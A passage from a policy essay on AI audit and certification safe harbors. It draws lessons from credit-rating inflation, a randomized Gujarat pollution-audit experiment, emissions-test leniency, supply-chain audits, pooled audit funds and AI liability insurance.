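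One test of a rating's legal value is whether it affects borrowing costs more once regulators accept it. In 2003 the SEC recognized DBRS, a Canadian agency that had been rating bonds for years. Behr and colleagues report that Kisgen and Strahan (2010) compared bond yields, the returns investors demand, before and after this decision. A lower yield means cheaper borrowing. DBRS's ratings had a significantly larger effect on yields once they counted for regulation. Recognition didn't give DBRS any new information about the borrowers, although some investors may have trusted the agency more because the SEC had approved it.

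Investors also paid for the legal treatment of high ratings on securities backed by commercial mortgages, which are loans on offices, shops and other business property. In 2002 American regulators reduced the capital required against highly rated securities of this kind. Stanton and Wallace (2018), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, found that the gap between their yields and those on corporate bonds then narrowed significantly for the AA and AAA grades, which benefited from the new rule.

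Borrowers can also seek legal value through rating shopping, in which they approach several agencies and use whichever ratings suit them. Shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. If each agency has a 20 percent chance of overrating a weak bond, and their errors are independent, a borrower that tries three agencies has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one inflated rating.

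In the corporate bond market, borrowers had limited ability to hide an unfavorable opinion, because Moody's and S&P rated virtually every bond that Fitch rated. But a borrower could add Fitch's rating to the other two. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, compared three reasons for doing so: to give investors more information, to shop for a better opinion, or to qualify for favorable treatment under regulations. They looked at which bonds had a Fitch rating, whether that rating helped predict defaults, and how it affected the extra yield that investors demanded for risk.

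Their evidence supported only the regulatory explanation. The additional ratings seemed to matter mainly where they affected a bond's regulatory status, and added little information about the borrower. A third rating is especially useful to a borrower when the first two fall on opposite sides of the investment-grade line. If a rule uses the lower of two ratings but the middle of three, a third rating above the line makes the bond investment grade, even though the first two ratings haven't changed.

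A safe harbor that accepted any approved auditor's certificate would let developers shop around more freely than these borrowers could. A developer could fail with two auditors, pass with a third and show the court only the last result.

### Did legal value make ratings less rigorous?

These studies show that people pay for legal recognition, but an agency could collect that money and still investigate properly. Behr and colleagues tested whether agencies rated more generously after the SEC's 1975 rules. They compared Moody's corporate bond ratings as of May 1975 with its initial ratings from July 1975 to December 1978, and counted the defaults in both groups through 1987. If Moody's standards had stayed the same, a Baa bond from the later group should have been about as safe as a Baa bond from the earlier one.

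Of the earlier bonds, 2.18 percent defaulted, and the later bonds' default rate was 4.28 percentage points higher. The difference shrank somewhat when the researchers compared bonds with the same rating, but it remained highly significant. When they followed each group for ten years instead of to the same end date, the difference was between 5.3 and 5.8 percentage points. The later bonds also did worse on a standard measure of financial health calculated from companies' accounts and share prices.

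Moody's appeared most generous where a rating had the greatest legal value. The published version of the study, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (2018), reports that later bonds rated Baa, the lowest investment grade, were 19 percent more likely to fall to speculative grade than earlier Baa bonds. Defaults also rose more among small companies, whose failures attract less attention and do less harm to an agency's reputation.

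Although Moody's had become more generous across most of the scale, it still ranked the bonds in roughly the right order. Among the later bonds, those rated Baa were 3.6 times as likely to default as those rated A, compared with 3.0 times among the earlier ones. Partnoy's claim that ratings have little or no information value is therefore stronger than this evidence supports. Behr and colleagues call their hypothesis less bold than his, since it requires only that the rules lowered the agencies' incentive to be accurate.

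The comparison has a weakness, because the later group consisted of newly issued bonds while the earlier group included bonds that companies had been repaying for years. The researchers found that the average companies in the two groups were similar in size, debt and profitability, and that moving the cutoff to other years didn't produce similar results. A larger problem for applying the result to AI audits is that the 1975 rules both made ratings more valuable under the law and protected the recognized agencies from new competitors. Either change could have made Moody's less careful. An accreditation scheme for AI auditors would have both effects if it approved only a few auditors.

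### Would more competition have helped?

If protection from competitors was the problem, approving more agencies should improve ratings. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) examined Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival of Moody's and S&P. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare the industries.

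Where Fitch gained more of the market, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. Companies rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when Fitch provided little competition, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was strong.

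Becker and Milbourn suggest that a good reputation is worth less to an agency if competitors will take much of its future business. They also tried to rule out other causes. Fitch didn't grow faster in industries where borrowing was booming, and accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch's share was high, so companies there weren't unusually hard to judge. They predicted Fitch's later growth in each industry from its 1995 market share, to reduce the risk that falling standards had attracted Fitch rather than resulted from its growth.

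*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), a later study, reexamined Fitch's market share with a different method of controlling for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between that share and the level of ratings. This weakens the claim that competition inflated ratings, but it does not settle whether competition made them worse at predicting defaults. Neither study provides evidence that a third major agency made the first two more rigorous, so this market does not support the case for licensing several AI auditors to raise standards through competition.

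### Mortgage securities and the rival explanations

The agencies' most damaging failure came in the years before 2008, when they gave top ratings to large numbers of securities based on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. When the housing market declined, many of these securities lost their top ratings and much of their value. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

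The downgrades show that the ratings were wrong but not why. The agencies may have used bad models. Issuers typically divided a pool of loans into slices. The lowest slice took the first losses, and the top slice took losses only after all the others. The top slice's safety depended on how likely the loans were to fail together. If two loans each have a 10 percent chance of failing, both will fail 1 percent of the time if they are independent, and 10 percent of the time if they always fail together. An agency that underestimated this correlation could honestly rate a dangerous security as safe. Partnoy had warned before the crisis that the agencies' models handled correlation poorly.

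Legal reliance on ratings can also encourage bad models. In an analysis for the Manhattan Institute, the economist Charles Calomiris argues that the most severe rating errors were predictable, so inexperience with new products doesn't explain them. He blames institutional money managers, who wanted high ratings on risky securities and encouraged the agencies to use models that ignored important risks. A fund manager can earn a better return from an overrated bond while appearing to obey a rule that allows only safe ones.

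Another explanation is the boom itself. When house prices are rising, few loans default, and lenders, investors and agencies may all become careless even without regulation encouraging it. In *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and the Crisis of 2007-2009* (2010), Stanton and Wallace tested part of this explanation on commercial mortgages. They found that lenders hadn't changed how they priced a given loan, and that defaults stayed in line with those of the 1970s and 1980s. But the agencies had allowed the lower slices to become too thin to protect the "safe" ones. If the lower slices make up 30 percent of a pool, they absorb losses of up to 30 percent before the top slice loses anything. At 15 percent, they provide half as much protection, even if the loans are just as good. Worse lending therefore can't explain this part of the collapse, though optimism at the agencies still might.

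The effect of issuers paying for ratings is the hardest to separate from the effect of legal reliance. Behr and colleagues could separate the two more easily because Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, five years before the SEC's rule. S&P switched only a year before the rule, but an analysis of that year suggested that the rule mattered more than S&P's switch.

*Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?* (Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a different event, the SEC's recognition of Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors. Before recognition, Egan-Jones changed its ratings sooner than an agency paid by issuers and responded more evenly to good and bad news. Both differences persisted afterward. The paper concluded that an agency's rating policy depended more on who paid it than on official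 status.

The two findings are compatible if legal value corrupts evaluations mainly when the party being evaluated is the customer. The evidence for this is thin, since Egan-Jones was only one agency, and Calomiris's example of fund managers shows that investors may want inflated ratings too. Still, a safe harbor in which developers hire their own auditors would give audits legal value and have the audited party pay for them, so legislators have reason to worry about both, whichever did more harm to credit ratings.

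### Removing ratings from the rules

Congress tried to end the rating agencies' legal privilege in 2010. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with other standards of creditworthiness.

Partnoy considers the bank regulators' response the most successful. A bank must now investigate whether a borrower has adequate capacity to repay, and look harder at larger or more complicated investments. It may use a rating, but it must also consider other evidence and make the decision itself. Credit unions received similar guidance. The SEC replaced its ratings test for money market funds with a requirement that a fund's board find that a security "presents minimal credit risks". The board must first consider matters such as the issuer's finances and its ability to repay in a crisis.

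References to ratings survived elsewhere. Federal statutes still required investment-grade ratings for highway and water projects when Partnoy wrote in 2017, and section 939A didn't change state law or international banking rules. Regulators even wrote new ones. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission made its requirements for certain letters of credit depend partly on whether a company had a rating of at least BBB−.

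Investors had also built ratings into their own rules. Cities, universities and pension funds continued to require minimum ratings in their investment policies, and CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund, increased its reliance on the three largest agencies in 2015. Partnoy calls this "stickiness" and warns policymakers who want to defer to private bodies in other fields about it. He also notes that Moody's share price rose by about 355 percent between the signing of Dodd-Frank and January 2017, compared with 112 percent for a broad index of American companies. The rise may have happened because companies issued more bonds in those years, but the reform didn't ruin the agencies.

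Replacing ratings can also weaken the protection they were supposed to provide. In 2009 insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital for mortgage securities and instead commissioned estimates of the losses on each security. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, found that the new system required enough capital to cover expected losses but not larger ones. If an insurer has written down a security to 70 and the security is estimated to pay 70, the insurer has no expected loss, even though the security might pay only 50 in a recession.

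By 2012 the new system required $3.73 billion of capital against these securities, where the old one would have required $19.36 billion. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020) found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* that by 2015 mortgage securities made up 40 percent of the high-yield assets in insurers' bond portfolios, mainly because insurers had stopped selling the poorly rated ones they already owned. In the published version, they identified the effect of the capital rules by comparing securities just on either side of the reform's cutoffs, and also found that insurers short of money were especially likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities.

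The reform removed the agencies' legal privilege in this part of the market, but regulators replaced ratings that may have been inflated with a rule that was too lenient. A legislature that abolished a failed safe harbor for certified AI would similarly have to choose between returning developers to ordinary liability and creating another protection that might be just as easy to earn.

### The dispute over private ratings

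Outside mortgage securities, insurers' capital requirements still depend heavily on ratings, and the debate has shifted to ratings that the public can't see. Life insurers have bought large amounts of private credit, meaning loans and similar investments that don't trade on public markets. Agencies often rate these investments in private letters to the issuer and selected investors. A private rating can lower an insurer's capital requirement just as a public one would, but outside analysts and journalists can't compare it with the investment's later performance.

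The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, says in its material on life insurers' investments that it has responded by requiring insurers to disclose more about complex holdings and raising capital charges for higher-risk assets. It has also adopted a procedure that lets its own analysts challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. In the auditing example, such challenges lower q, the share of lax certificates that are given legal effect, because a successful challenge removes an inflated rating's legal value without reducing that of accurate ratings.

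The dispute continued through 2026. Insurance Business' *Global capital revamp puts complex assets and FundedRe in regulators' sights* lists a more structured regime for private letter ratings among the proposals before American regulators. Capstone's *Insurers' Increasing Exposure to Private Credit Attracts Regulators' Scrutiny* reports that the US Treasury has begun working with state regulators on insurers' private credit. Capstone expects more disclosure and possibly new capital requirements, but not a ban.

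Insurers' defenders doubt that much needs fixing. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) found that insurers with more private debt weren't financially weaker than others, and that increases in a company's private debt weren't associated with a higher estimated risk of insolvency. Insurance Business' *Are insurers making too many risky investment bets?* reports that the life insurers' trade group denies that capital rules drive these investments. The group says that long-term assets naturally suit companies with long-term obligations.

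The same article describes an investment for which the life insurer Athene would have needed twice as much capital if the investment had taken a different legal form. The saving came from the investment's structure rather than a generous rating, but it gives insurers a reason to consider legal form as well as risk. The finding that insurers remain healthy is useful evidence against an immediate crisis, but weaker evidence that private ratings are accurate. Inflated ratings would make an insurer's capital look more adequate than it is, and many of these loans have not yet been through a severe recession.

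AI certificates could create the same secrecy problem. If a developer shows the full audit report only to a court and the body that supervises its auditor, independent researchers can't learn which auditors tend to miss defects. The supervisory body then has to make the comparisons that investors and academics made for public bond ratings.

### How closely AI certificates resemble ratings

AI certificates most resemble credit ratings where a certificate brings automatic legal protection and the developer hires the auditor. The developer would then have the same reason to pay for an undeserved certificate as a bond issuer had to pay for an undeserved AA rating. California's March 2025 draft would have created this situation, but the enacted law is much further from it. A capital rule gives every AA rating the same effect, whereas a California jury can decide that a particular audit is worthless.

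In some respects AI certificates would be more fragile than ratings. Generous agencies still ranked bonds in roughly the right order, so an investor who knew that all the grades were too high could adjust. A pass-or-fail certificate has no order to preserve, so once an auditor passes everyone, its certificates contain no information. A scheme with several grades, such as the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, would still give customers and courts some information if auditors became too generous. It would also let a legislature increase protection gradually from one grade to the next, which would reduce the pressure at any single threshold.

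Bond investors could also compare a rating with the bond's yield, which reflected the market's view of its risk, and some did so every day with their own money at stake. No comparable price shows how dangerous an AI system is. A bond default is easy to recognize and count, whereas an AI system may harm people who never discover the cause. Bond investors also chose to take a risk, unlike a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

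The comparison fails in the other direction if the government checks auditors closely. The SEC gave the three original rating agencies their legal status without first testing the accuracy of their ratings, and left that status in place for decades. If developers believed a threat like Ball's to strip a failed auditor's clients of their protection, lax certificates would lose much of their value, and the threshold in the example would rise or disappear.

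A legislature could make a safe harbor for certified AI systems easier to undo by giving it an expiry date. Lenders, insurers and government buyers may start requiring AI certificates in their own contracts, as investors did with ratings, and a court or legislature would then find it harder to admit that the certificates mean little. If the protection lapsed after, say, five years unless renewed, legislators would have to examine the auditors' record before too many contracts depended on the certificates.

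## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Borrowers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the law gave those ratings much of their value, so researchers have struggled to tell which arrangement did more damage. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists separated the two more clearly by changing who hired pollution auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, while the legal consequences of an audit stayed the same.

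### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court order has required heavily polluting factories in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and agreed on a price. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes strict formal safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, renewed every two years, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. If an auditor filed a false report, the regulator could withdraw its certificate and void its reports for other clients, much as Ball would strip protection from every client of a failed AI auditor. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480)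 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two nearly equal groups and left one under the old system for two years. They assigned each factory in the other group an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

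Near the end, the colleges also checked some factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found, perhaps because it was cheaper to make up a number just under the limit than to measure a clean factory.

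| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at factories where the new rules applied, so the reforms probably did not work only by attracting more honest auditors.

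Factories under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The difference is partly due to a few factories in the other group with extreme readings, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit their influence.

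Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties. An honest report gave a factory a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases just above the limit.

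### Which of the changes mattered

Every factory in the reformed group got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but there is weaker evidence about two of them. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at factories under the old system, where they had not expected back-checks.

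Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. If factories had still chosen their auditors, lenient auditors would have kept winning clients despite the back-checks. If the regulator had assigned auditors but left the price below the cost of the work, auditors would still have skipped measurements. Higher pay without back-checks would have given auditors little reason to do more work.

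Back-checks alone could do more in a safe harbor for AI than they did in Gujarat if a failed back-check cancelled the certificate. In the earlier model of legal value, a lenient auditor loses its advantage once developers expect many of its certificates to fail. The Gujarat back-checks measured auditors' accuracy and later affected their pay, but had no consequences for factories with false reports.

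AI auditors would also be harder to check than pollution auditors, because competent evaluators can disagree about the same system. When they do, paying auditors for accuracy would reward them for agreeing with the second inspector, even if the second inspector was wrong. Accuracy pay would work best for narrow results, such as how often the self-driving application misses pedestrians at dusk. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may not have been long enough for auditors and second inspectors to start colluding.

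### When auditors compete for clients

New York requires cars to pass an emissions test at a licensed private station and fixes the price, so stations can't compete by charging less. Most stations also repair cars, and one that passes a polluting car may keep the car's owner as a customer. Owners were 11 percent less likely to return the next year to a station that had failed their car.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010. Each additional station within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Only about 7 percent of cars failed, so each extra competitor let through about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

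The researchers controlled for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighborhood, because busy areas might have had cleaner cars. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, were not more lenient when they had competitors nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of newer cars, whose results were harder to manipulate, or of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. These comparisons support the explanation that stations cheated to keep customers.

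The result for newer cars is a warning for AI audits. AI auditors often have wide discretion over what to test and which defects count as serious, so competition among them is likely to do more damage than it would if the test left little room for judgment.

New stations responded about four times as strongly to each nearby competitor as established ones did, but a new station with no competitors nearby was stricter than average. Every AI verifier that California designates in the first years will be new to the work. Some may have only a handful of possible clients, so losing one could threaten the business, while a station can easily survive losing one motorist.

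In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of its licensed stations, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. The leniency might have been worse without this enforcement, but licensing didn't eliminate it.

### Which auditors report more violations

Large companies often hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified that the factory met a respected labor standard.

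Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 audits that one large firm carried out in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory over time to control for lasting differences between factories. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer, auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations, or 5.9 instead of an average of 6.5. When the audit team included someone who had audited the factory before, they reported 4 percent fewer.

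The number of violations reported also varied with the makeup of the audit team. Teams reported about 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken. They also reported more violations as their experience grew, though the increase shrank with each additional year. All-women teams reported about 6 percent more violations than all-men teams, and mixed teams about 7 percent more. A rule about payment would therefore not address some differences between auditors, and a supervisor of AI auditors should keep records on teams as well as firms.

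This study had no back-checks to show whether the extra violations were real. Short and colleagues also relied on buyers' decisions about who paid, although their interviews suggested that those decisions were unrelated to a factory's record. The 8 percent difference is much smaller than the change in Gujarat, perhaps because only the source of payment differed, or because a single large firm did the audits and had its own reputation to protect, whoever paid.

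### What the AI laws and bills do

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an August 2026 essay in AI Frontiers reposted by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that most American schemes repeat Gujarat's original design. Developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers under Connecticut's pilot, California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that followed the Great American AI Act draft. Government would approve the verifiers but would not assign them to developers.

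The essay discusses the version of SB 813 that offered a shield from liability. The act Governor Newsom signed in September has no shield, but it still lets the developer choose its auditor. The developer can mention an audit in court even if an IVO didn't conduct it. Connecticut's limit would give a developer at most five verification bodies to choose from.

The FRONTIER Act would keep the earlier draft's requirement that the largest developers hire licensed IVOs. One supporter, writing in Fortune (2026), points out that public companies don't decide whether their own financial statements deserve a clean audit. But public companies do hire and pay the accountants who decide, so the comparison supports using licensed outsiders but doesn't answer the criticism that developers choose and pay their own auditors. Ohio's HB 628 and Illinois's annual audit requirement would face the same criticism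 unless someone other than the developer picks the auditor. Requiring audits guarantees some business for auditors as a group, but each auditor still has to compete for clients.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems across American industries and finds large differences in their design. For example, public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private bodies test children's toys. Whether the inspector is public or private usually determines whether the inspected party pays. But Duflo and colleagues knew of no market for private auditors in which the audited company didn't hire the auditor. A legislature that wants to keep private AI auditors but stop developers from choosing them would have few precedents to copy.

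### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of the current schemes reply that competition, licensing and reputation will discipline verifiers. They expect competing verifiers to develop better tests, and those that become known for missing dangers to lose their licenses or their customers' trust.

Competition among verifiers gives paying customers more of what they want. If developers want to find their own defects, they will look for a verifier with good tests, and may choose a better one than a regulator would assign. If they want only the certificate, which a legal reward makes more likely, competition pushes verifiers toward leniency, as it did at New York's emissions stations.

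Reputation had some effect even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But 29 percent of readings were still false reports of compliance. Gujarat also licensed auditors and threatened to void a dishonest auditor's other reports. Yet the regulator thought the audits too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so auditors faced very little oversight. The case for relying on reputation and licensing is therefore strongest if the government regularly measures verifiers' accuracy and uses the results to decide who keeps a license.

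Fathom supports a competitive market for verification, but says such a market fits voluntary verification more naturally than the mandatory verification it wants for catastrophic risks. It leaves open whether a single body should do the mandatory verification. It also criticizes OpenAI's proposal for letting developers hire their own auditor without the protections that would come with government-licensed evaluators.

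### Assignment by government

In the simplest alternative, developers still pay for the audit, but a public body assigns the auditor and sets the fee. Auditors then get no extra work by being lenient. Assigning auditors at random also makes it harder for officials to favor a developer, although they could still approve only friendly auditors.

Assigning auditors is difficult to combine with a voluntary scheme, because a developer could apply, learn that it had been assigned a strict auditor, and withdraw. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to the audit before learning who would conduct it, and pay for it even if it later gave up the protection. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, nearly 30 percent of the factories filed no audit in the first year of the experiment.

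Assigning auditors would also prevent a careful developer from showing customers its quality by choosing an auditor with a reputation for strictness. The government could preserve that signal by letting developers buy further audits from anyone they like, with legal protection depending only on the assigned audit.

A bigger problem with random assignment is that auditors differ in expertise. If only one of three approved bodies understands AI systems that design proteins, a random draw would send such a system to the wrong auditor two times out of three. The government could draw only among bodies qualified for each type of system, but with one or two in a category there would be little left to randomize. It could instead make bodies compete for a contract to audit every developer in a category for several years. The winner would have no reason to please individual developers, but it would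 want to please whoever awarded the next contract. Developers would also have nowhere else to go if it did poor work.

### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund, not the developers, would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, this came to between about $10 million and $50 million a year per company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors on average.

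Linking contributions to investment lets the audit fund's budget grow with the industry. A developer's payment also doesn't depend on what its auditor reports, as long as the developer can't easily stop paying. A voluntary fund is vulnerable because a few large contributors could threaten to leave after a critical report. Developers that never joined would also escape both the cost and the scrutiny. A law could require contributions, which would then be much like a tax that pays for audits.

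According to Fathom, Anthropic has also called for pooled funding, along with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Support from a large developer makes such a fund more likely, but it also gives that developer a chance to influence the fund's rules.

Audit fees are only one source of dependence. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may own shares in the companies they examine or hope to work for them later. METR took no payment for its reviews of Anthropic, yet worried about losing access if it criticized redactions. Paying auditors from a fund would not remove that pressure if developers still controlled access, so the rules would also have to give those auditors a right to the records and systems they need.

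### Rotation

Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors that work with only one developer, much as the United Kingdom requires for the auditors of listed companies. After the Enron accounting scandal, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission urged Congress to require such rotation in the United States, but Congress didn't.

Short and colleagues found that audit teams with a returning member reported 4 percent fewer violations. Rotating auditors addresses this familiarity, but the audited company is still the customer. In Gujarat, factories had to change auditors after three years and could replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation may even help lenient auditors, because clients regularly have to look for a new auditor.

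Changing auditors is also inefficient when they need a long time to learn about a client. METR's team spent eleven weeks on a single investigation of Anthropic, and a new body would have to repeat much of the groundwork. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. A scheme could also keep the same audit firm and replace some of its auditors, because the supply-chain study's result was about individual auditors returning to a factory.

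### Payment by customers

Miles Brundage, who led the work on AI Assurance Levels, told Fortune (2026) that large companies that buy AI systems might demand audits and pay for them, to make sure a model works as promised and has no hidden risks. He said insurers and investors might demand audits too. His nonprofit promotes independent audits, and its funders include Fathom and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurance business where Trout works.

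The supply-chain study offers some support for having the buyer pay, since auditors reported more violations when it did. Those buyers had brands to protect. A company that buys a chatbot for its customers to use has a similar interest in finding faults, and a stronger one if a safe harbor protects only the developer and leaves the company exposed to lawsuits.

But customers don't care equally about every danger. A delivery company wants to know whether its self-driving application will damage parcels, and may care less about a risk to pedestrians if someone else would pay for the injury. Few customers have reason to pay on their own for an investigation into whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Each would also prefer to let another customer pay and then read the report. Customers could share the cost, but that would be another pooled fund with different contributors.

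### Insurers as the auditor's client

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money when the harm occurs, so it has a reason to commission an honest audit before setting a price. Of the arrangements discussed here, this is the only one in which the auditor's client pays for the victims' losses.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because the insurer will pay for losses. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can make the client bear part of each loss, charge riskier clients more, inspect them, or refuse to pay when a client breaks the policy's safety conditions. Some insurers have written safety codes and paid for research. Others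 have set prices too low to win business, or encouraged clients to comply only on paper and hide information.

Trout expects insurers to help least with small risks and defective products, where customers already punish careless sellers. He thinks insurers are more promising for catastrophes that hurt third parties. A LawAI post explains part of the reason using the example of house fires. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbors, but the owner ignores that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every fire it prevents, so it has more reason than any one owner to pay for prevention. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI companies could gain from safety research that no single company would fund.

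If insurers compete for the same few developers, though, each may be tempted to inspect less and charge less, like an emissions station that doesn't want to lose a driver. An insurer has to pay only if a disaster happens, perhaps after the managers who set the price have left. Trout proposes a narrow mandate that leads to one specialized insurer covering the main developers against catastrophes, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want the insurer to inspect them properly. He would bar insurers owned entirely by the one company they cover, since that company would again be judging itself.

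He doesn't expect this market to appear without government action, and insurers have been trying to reduce their coverage of AI risks. Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, and more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

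A few specialist insurers cover AI, and some ask about a client's safeguards first. Their policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Requiring developers to carry billions of dollars of cover today might shut them out of the market instead of bringing in inspectors.

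Insurers are retreating partly because they can't see which models their clients use or whether the safeguards those clients describe exist. CSIS recommends that governments license IVOs to supply this information. Insurance is therefore less of a substitute for verification than its supporters suggest. Exposure to risk is supposed to make insurers demand good audits, but they need good audits before they can price that risk. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS says that even then it lacked a system for verifying clients' security.

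Insurers also fear that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. CSIS proposes that the federal government cover the extreme losses that private insurers can't bear. This could bring insurers back, but they would have little reason to prevent losses above the point where the government starts paying. Trout thinks inspection by insurers could do the most good in preventing these catastrophes.

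### How a liability shield weakens the insurer

A liability insurer pays only when its client is legally responsible. Suppose an insurer has promised to pay up to $200 million for a disaster. A thorough inspection would cost $2 million and reduce the chance of a full payout from 3 percent to 1 percent. This would lower the insurer's expected payout by $4 million, so the inspection is worth buying.

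If a safe harbor blocks 60 percent of these claims, the inspection still prevents as many disasters but saves the insurer only $1.6 million, so the insurer no longer buys it. On these figures, the inspection isn't worthwhile for the insurer once the safe harbor blocks more than half of the claims. Koivula and Tlaie therefore say that strong liability laws are necessary for insurers to encourage rigorous assessments.

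If the legal shield depends on a certificate, the certificate saves the insurer money however the auditor reached the decision. An insurer that commissions the audit may therefore want a lenient auditor, for the same reason the developer does. It would still care about claims that the shield doesn't block, such as those over recklessness, and might pay for a private inspection that looks only at the risk of such claims.

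An insurer's incentive to look for defects also depends on the size of the claims that are shielded. Under Ball's variant with full protection up to $500 million, an insurer with a $300 million policy would owe nothing on a shielded claim unless the damage passed $500 million, so it would have almost no reason to look for defects that cause ordinary accidents. Under the SAFETY Act's cap for anti-terrorism products, by contrast, the seller stays liable up to the amount of insurance it must carry. A similar cap for AI would leave the insurer paying the first part of every successful claim, whether or not the developer held a certificate.

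## Privacy seals and which companies seek certification

Economists use the term adverse selection for the tendency of riskier parties to be the most eager to obtain a protection or label, as when people who expect a loss buy insurance against it. A safe harbor could likewise attract riskier AI developers, and certified developers might then be more dangerous on average than uncertified ones, even if the audit is fairly good.

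*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites two findings that suggest when adverse selection happens. People who buy annuities, which pay an income for life, live longer than people who don't. But new drivers in France who bought more insurance did not make more claims, probably because they did not yet know how well they drove. Adverse selection depends on applicants knowing something about their own risk that others can't see, and an AI developer with unpublished test results usually has such knowledge.

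### When worse companies apply more often

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 100 are bad. If one in ten good firms and three in ten bad firms apply for a certificate, the applicants are 90 good firms and 30 bad ones.

| | Good firms | Bad firms | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Certified if the auditor passes everyone | 90 | 30 | 25% |
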